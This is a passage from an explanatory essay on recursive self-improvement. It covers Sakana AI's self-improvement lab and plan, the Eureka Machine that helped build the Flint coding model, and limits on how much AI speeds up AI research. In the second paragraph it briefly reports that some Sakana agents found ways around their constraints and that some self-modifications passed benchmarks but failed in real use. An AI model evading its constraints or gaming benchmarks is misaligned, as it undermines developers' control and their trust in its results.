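The Japanese company Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. In an earlier project in 2024, it used an evolutionary loop in which a language model wrote new methods for training language models. One of them, DiscoPOP, trains a model on preferences between answers. This partly answers Byrnes, since a search did find a new learning method, but the language model that wrote the method had learned from human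 work.

Sakana AI's plan has four phases. The company wants to build models designed to act as agents, then use them as automated scientists. The third phase is full self-improvement, in which agents would write and test the code of their own underlying models. In the fourth, countries with modest computing resources would be able to build such systems. Sakana AI reports that some self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and that some agents found ways around their constraints.

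The startup Recursive Superintelligence has gone further in letting AI work on the model itself. Its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, builds and tests them, and uses the results to choose what to try next. In October 2026 the company released Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop. The company says the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of Flint, including the training data, the training recipes and the network's structure (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). A small team of people and agents built Flint in under four months.

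This removes one restriction of the self-editing agents, because the product is a new language model. It doesn't show how much slower the team would have been without the Eureka Machine. The process would be self-improving only if each new model made the research system better at building the next one. A model designed to fit on a laptop seems unlikely to replace whatever runs the Eureka Machine.

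### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Pope thinks AI research could speed up sharply around the time AIs contribute more to it than people do, because each advance can then help produce the next. He doesn't expect a jump as large as the one that culture brought, because nothing in this process would suddenly unlock a way of learning vastly faster than all earlier ones.

AI already improves some of the software this research depends on. Organon also wrote kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. Ahmed and colleagues report that it beat the competing systems on three of four test workloads, with kernels up to 1.67 times as fast as those of its strongest competitor. Constantin reports that, according to Nvidia, the Eureka Machine wrote code that made Flint run 55 percent faster on one kind of Nvidia computer.

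These gains are for particular programs, and research as a whole can gain much less. When AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, total training time fell by only about 1 percent. The sharp rise that Pope describes would require AI to speed up most of the work, including the parts delayed by people's decisions or long training runs.
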